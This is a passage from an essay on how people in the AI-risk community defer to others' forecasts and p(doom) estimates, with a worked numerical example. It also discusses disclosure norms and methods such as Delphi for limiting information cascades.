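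Both rules may have worked well in many other places, but they conflict over alignment, so one of them must fail there. If a person can't tell which, she should say so. Combining their answers into one number would make her beliefs less accurate, and she can only resolve the conflict by finding out when each rule works.

Ngo agreed about opening boxes when there is time. He doubted that worldviews are always so local, since an environmentalist and a free-market economist may each know little about the other's subject and still be sure that the details will prove them right. People also often have to act before they can settle which rule fails. The two came to suspect that they mostly agreed. The commenter's method is clearly better for someone choosing which arguments to study, but it gives very little help to the funder who has to decide how to spend $10 million by Friday.

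A newcomer could still ask Yudkowsky's readers which constraint convinced them, then look for cases where that constraint has failed. This is much easier than deciding whether to give his view a weight of 10% or 30%.

### Deferring on strategy

Ngo thought one piece of Yudkowsky's past advice was fairly easy to judge. It had led people to start technical alignment work much earlier than they otherwise would have, and Ngo expected Shah to agree that this was robustly good.

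*The problem of graceful deference*, an essay on the same forum, casts doubt on that example. Its writer calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI but thinks that deferring to him did harm. The essay attributes several "founder effects" to him, meaning habits that a group keeps because of who started it. One was apparently putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. The writer blames no single person and calls the result "a distributed correlated failure, caused by deference".

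Ngo's preferred method, judging people by their past advice, has the same problem as judging them by their forecasts. Two people who admire Yudkowsky can disagree about whether his advice over twenty years was good, because nobody knows how far an earlier campaign against building AGI would have got.

The writer also gives a personal example. When asked why they chose a research topic, they talked about the range of possible agents and how people might set an AI's values. That explanation was true, but the writer wishes they had started with the main reason, which was that Yudkowsky had been working on the subject, it seemed interesting, and they knew mathematics.

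Shared advice can do more damage than shared estimates. If a hundred people copy a p(doom) of 50%, they may still choose different jobs. If they copy a plan, they all do the same work, and nobody covers what the plan leaves out. Ngo's method limits this somewhat. If a hundred funders each give 30% of their budgets to Yudkowsky's strategy and it is mistaken, the field loses 30% of its money. If they each fund only the strategy of the adviser they trust most, and they all pick Yudkowsky, the field loses all of it.

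## Reporting practices meant to limit copying

In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT blames deference to Yudkowsky for some of the field's strategic mistakes. He asks people to disclose their deference rather than stop deferring: "We just have to say that we're deferring." A listener who hears "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does" can check whether Yudkowsky really thinks so and look for mistakes in his reasons, but wouldn't know whose reasons to examine if twenty people gave the same opinion without naming a source.

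### Saying whom one follows

Clarke had made this request about AI timelines in October 2022 and gave three examples of a good answer. In the first, a person has spent half an hour putting her own numbers into the bio anchors report and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. The second person defers to Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the question most. The third has no view of his own and doesn't know whom to defer to. Clarke also wanted anyone who asks for a timeline to ask how the person arrived at it. He thought disclosure would improve how people defer, because describing their method would make them check whether it makes sense.

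The same habit could work for p(doom). Suppose five colleagues each say 10%, and each adds that the figure comes from Carlsmith's report with one premise changed. A listener then knows she has heard variations on one argument, so she won't update on it five times. She can also spot outdated figures, such as "about 5%, from Carlsmith", a number Carlsmith has since dropped.

In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (November 2025), TsviBT explains why people rarely admit that they are deferring. In communities that value debate, someone who makes a claim is supposed to defend it or give it up. Someone who took the claim from another person can't defend it well, so she may bluff. He suggests that she instead name the person she trusts, say that this person has answered critics so far, and tell the challenger to debate that person. This only works if listeners treat it as a respectable answer. TsviBT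 thinks they should, and that the least respectable option is to defer while pretending not to.

Naming sources has drawbacks too. People have to remember where they heard things, and they get less credit for sounding clever. Listeners also learn whom to follow, which TsviBT counts as a benefit, but this could send even more people to the same few names. A newcomer could read Clarke's tally of the people most followed on timelines as a list of recommendations.

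Cotra, whom his respondents named more than anyone else, has since given the kind of answer he wanted. She wrote that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, because she thinks they understand the important arguments about as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the latest AI systems. Her disclosure lets readers see that her timelines and Greenblatt's are partly the same opinion.

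### Publishing one's own figure

Aird proposed a different habit in *Independent impressions* (September 2021). He acts on his all-things-considered credence, but tries to feel comfortable reporting his independent impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to say which of the two he is giving. He wanted to prevent information cascades and worried that communities' beliefs might otherwise become too certain and too alike.

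Although Lewis favors epistemic modesty, he had reached nearly the same rule in 2017. He added a third judge, Charlie, to his oak tree example. Adam is again at 80% and Beatrice at 40%, and Charlie is also at 40%. If Beatrice averages her estimate with Adam's and announces 60%, the three public figures average 60%, while the three independent impressions average 53%. The public average is too high because it counts Adam's estimate one and a half times. Lewis concluded that the most useful figure to publish is usually the one a person reaches before adjusting for other people's views, and that the adjusted figure is mostly for private use.

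Thomas Larsen, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that superforecasters' views on AI and its risks deserve almost no weight, and that people should defer less in general. He wrote that when everybody keeps adjusting to everybody else, there is less original thought, there are more cascades, and people hold their beliefs less clearly than whoever first worked them out. He wants people to speak from their own view even if they expect to be wrong more often, because listeners learn more from it. Someone replied that clear labelling is the better remedy, and that people's circles also shape which counterarguments they look for, so a community can fall into groupthink even while everyone in it reports an inside view.

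Greenblatt follows a milder version of this practice. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) argues that nobody can pin down when transformative AI will arrive and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. In his reply, Greenblatt put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In a footnote, he says he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his non-deferring view, "to avoid deference cascades". If he deferred fully, his range would be a bit wider and his median later, though he would also give more probability to very short timelines. His published figures therefore lie somewhere between his deferring and non-deferring views. He thinks the gap is small, but readers can't work out either view exactly.

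### Five people, reporting twice

Suppose a respected forecaster puts p(doom) at 10%, and five colleagues all know it. Eve has never worked through the question, so she adopts the forecaster's figure. The others mix it with their own:

| Person | Independent impression | Weight on the forecaster's 10% | All-things-considered credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2% | 75% | 8% |
| Bob | 10% | 50% | 10% |
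| Carol | 30% | 75% | 15% |
| Dan | 50% | 90% | 14% |
| Eve | none | 100% | 10% |

If they report their all-things-considered credences, a reader sees five estimates between 8% and 15%, averaging 11.4%, and will probably think they broadly agree. She can't tell that the forecaster's figure makes up 78% of that average, or that Dan and Ann reached very different conclusions on their own. If the forecaster moves to 30%, the average rises to 27%, and all five people will seem to have become alarmed, though only one has changed his mind about the evidence.

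If they report independent impressions instead, the reader sees that four people have formed a view, with estimates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and that one has not. The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. The reader can then add the forecaster and count each person once, for an average of about 20%.

However, her average no longer reflects how much each person trusts their own estimate. Dan trusts the forecaster nine times as much as himself, perhaps because he has only spent an afternoon on the subject, but his 50% now counts as much as Carol's 30%. Without Dan the average would be 13%.

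The reader learns most when people report their estimates from before and after deferring and name the forecaster they deferred to. Dan moved 36 of the 40 points between his own figure and the forecaster's, so the reader can work out that he gave the forecaster a weight of 90%. The same calculation works for Ann and Carol, but not for Bob, whose own figure already matched the forecaster's. Each person has to report three things instead of the usual one.

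### Objections

The independent figures are less accurate on average if the forecaster does know more. Pooling all five answers can make up for this, but someone who asks only Dan hears 50%, even though Dan would bet at 14%. The practice therefore suits researchers who collect many estimates, but it could mislead a journalist or official who hears only one. Labels may also be lost when others repeat the figures, as happened with the two figures Hinton gave METR.

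Publishing one figure and acting on another can also look dishonest. A commenter on Lewis's essay imagined a medical researcher who finds evidence that dental floss causes cancer but can't persuade other dentists. If she announces her strong suspicion and keeps flossing, people may conclude that she doesn't believe her own results. The commenter thought she would always have to report both the credence she published and the one she acted on. Similarly, if someone gives a p(doom) of 50% but saves for retirement as usual, people may wonder what they really think.

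One commenter replied to Aird by suggesting that people also act on their own impressions. People know their own reasons in detail, whereas someone acting on a borrowed belief may find out later that the person she borrowed it from would have considered her project useless. Aird agreed with that point but thought skills often matter more. If Alice and Bob respect each other's judgement but disagree about which problem is most important, and each is much better suited to the problem the other favours, both should be happy to swap.

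A rule asking everyone for an independent impression also rewards people for inventing one, as some respondents to Clarke's survey may have done. TsviBT describes people who oppose genetic engineering because others do, find this awkward to admit, and make up reasons they can't defend. Eve could easily say 10% and call it her own impression. One Eve barely changes the average in the example, but twenty lower it from 20% to 12%, and readers trust it too much because every estimate is labeled independent.

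A label doesn't improve the judgement behind it either. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied to TsviBT that people planning a career in AI safety shouldn't have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy, because they could have become experts on those questions themselves. TsviBT agreed that the deference had done harm, but said that each question could take a career, and that newcomers can't do all that work before they start.

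In *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* (March 2026), a newcomer describes half-seriously considering assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the resulting timeline. The writer could then have said exactly whom they were following and why, as Clarke asks, but somebody who picks a forecaster that way can't tell when the forecaster has gone wrong. The writer now thinks that deferring deliberately, after studying some of the arguments, is better than deferring blindly even to good sources, and that developing one's own judgement is better still. They also warn that thinking about how to defer can feel rigorous and humble while it keeps a person from ever forming a view, and this criticism fairly applies to anybody who spends more time labelling a p(doom) than examining it.

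The hardest objection to answer is that few people can tell their two credences apart. Greenblatt says he can't fully separate his, because his views come from talking to many different people. TsviBT lists some warning signs of hidden deference, such as connecting an idea with whoever holds it, being unable to recall the arguments for it, or feeling nervous about saying the opposite. But he mentored many newcomers to AI safety and never worked out how to make them see that they were absorbing a consensus when they asked established researchers what mattered.

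A commenter on Aird's post suggested a division of labour in which people whose main contribution is their opinions would try to attend mostly to evidence and ignore other people's conclusions. Their beliefs would then be a poorer guide for their own decisions but more useful to everyone else. They would have to keep up this habit for years, but nobody would need to subtract other people's influence afterwards.

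### Asking before anyone hears a number

A group can limit copying by collecting estimates before its members hear each other's. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, works this way. A coordinator sends each expert a questionnaire, then returns an anonymous summary of the estimates and the reasons for them. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can't give a senior person's estimate extra weight, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

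Metaculus hides its pooled forecast for a time after a question opens so that the earliest forecasters can't copy it. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts alone before they saw their teammates' figures.

Keeping estimates private is meant to limit anchoring as well as deference, because people can't anchor on a number they haven't seen. It also protects the pooled figure. As *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* points out, surveys and prediction markets are only as good as the independence of the people in them.

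Readers have to do without the pooled forecast while it is hidden, and hiding it protects against copying only until it appears. If 50 people forecast in the hidden period and 500 more then adjust toward what they see, the question will list 550 forecasters but may contain little more than 50 independent opinions. In Delphi surveys, later rounds also tend to bring answers closer together, and Lorenz's experiment in Zurich found that closer answers aren't necessarily more accurate. An organiser can address this by publishing the first round next to the last, so that readers see how far people disagreed before they heard from one another.

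In about a minute, a team could limit copying in its p(doom) estimates by agreeing on a definition and a date and having everyone write down a figure before anybody speaks. In a group that has talked about AI risk for years, Hinton's 10% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty will already have influenced those figures a good deal. The organiser can at least ask people to write down, next to their own number, any other people's numbers they remember hearing.
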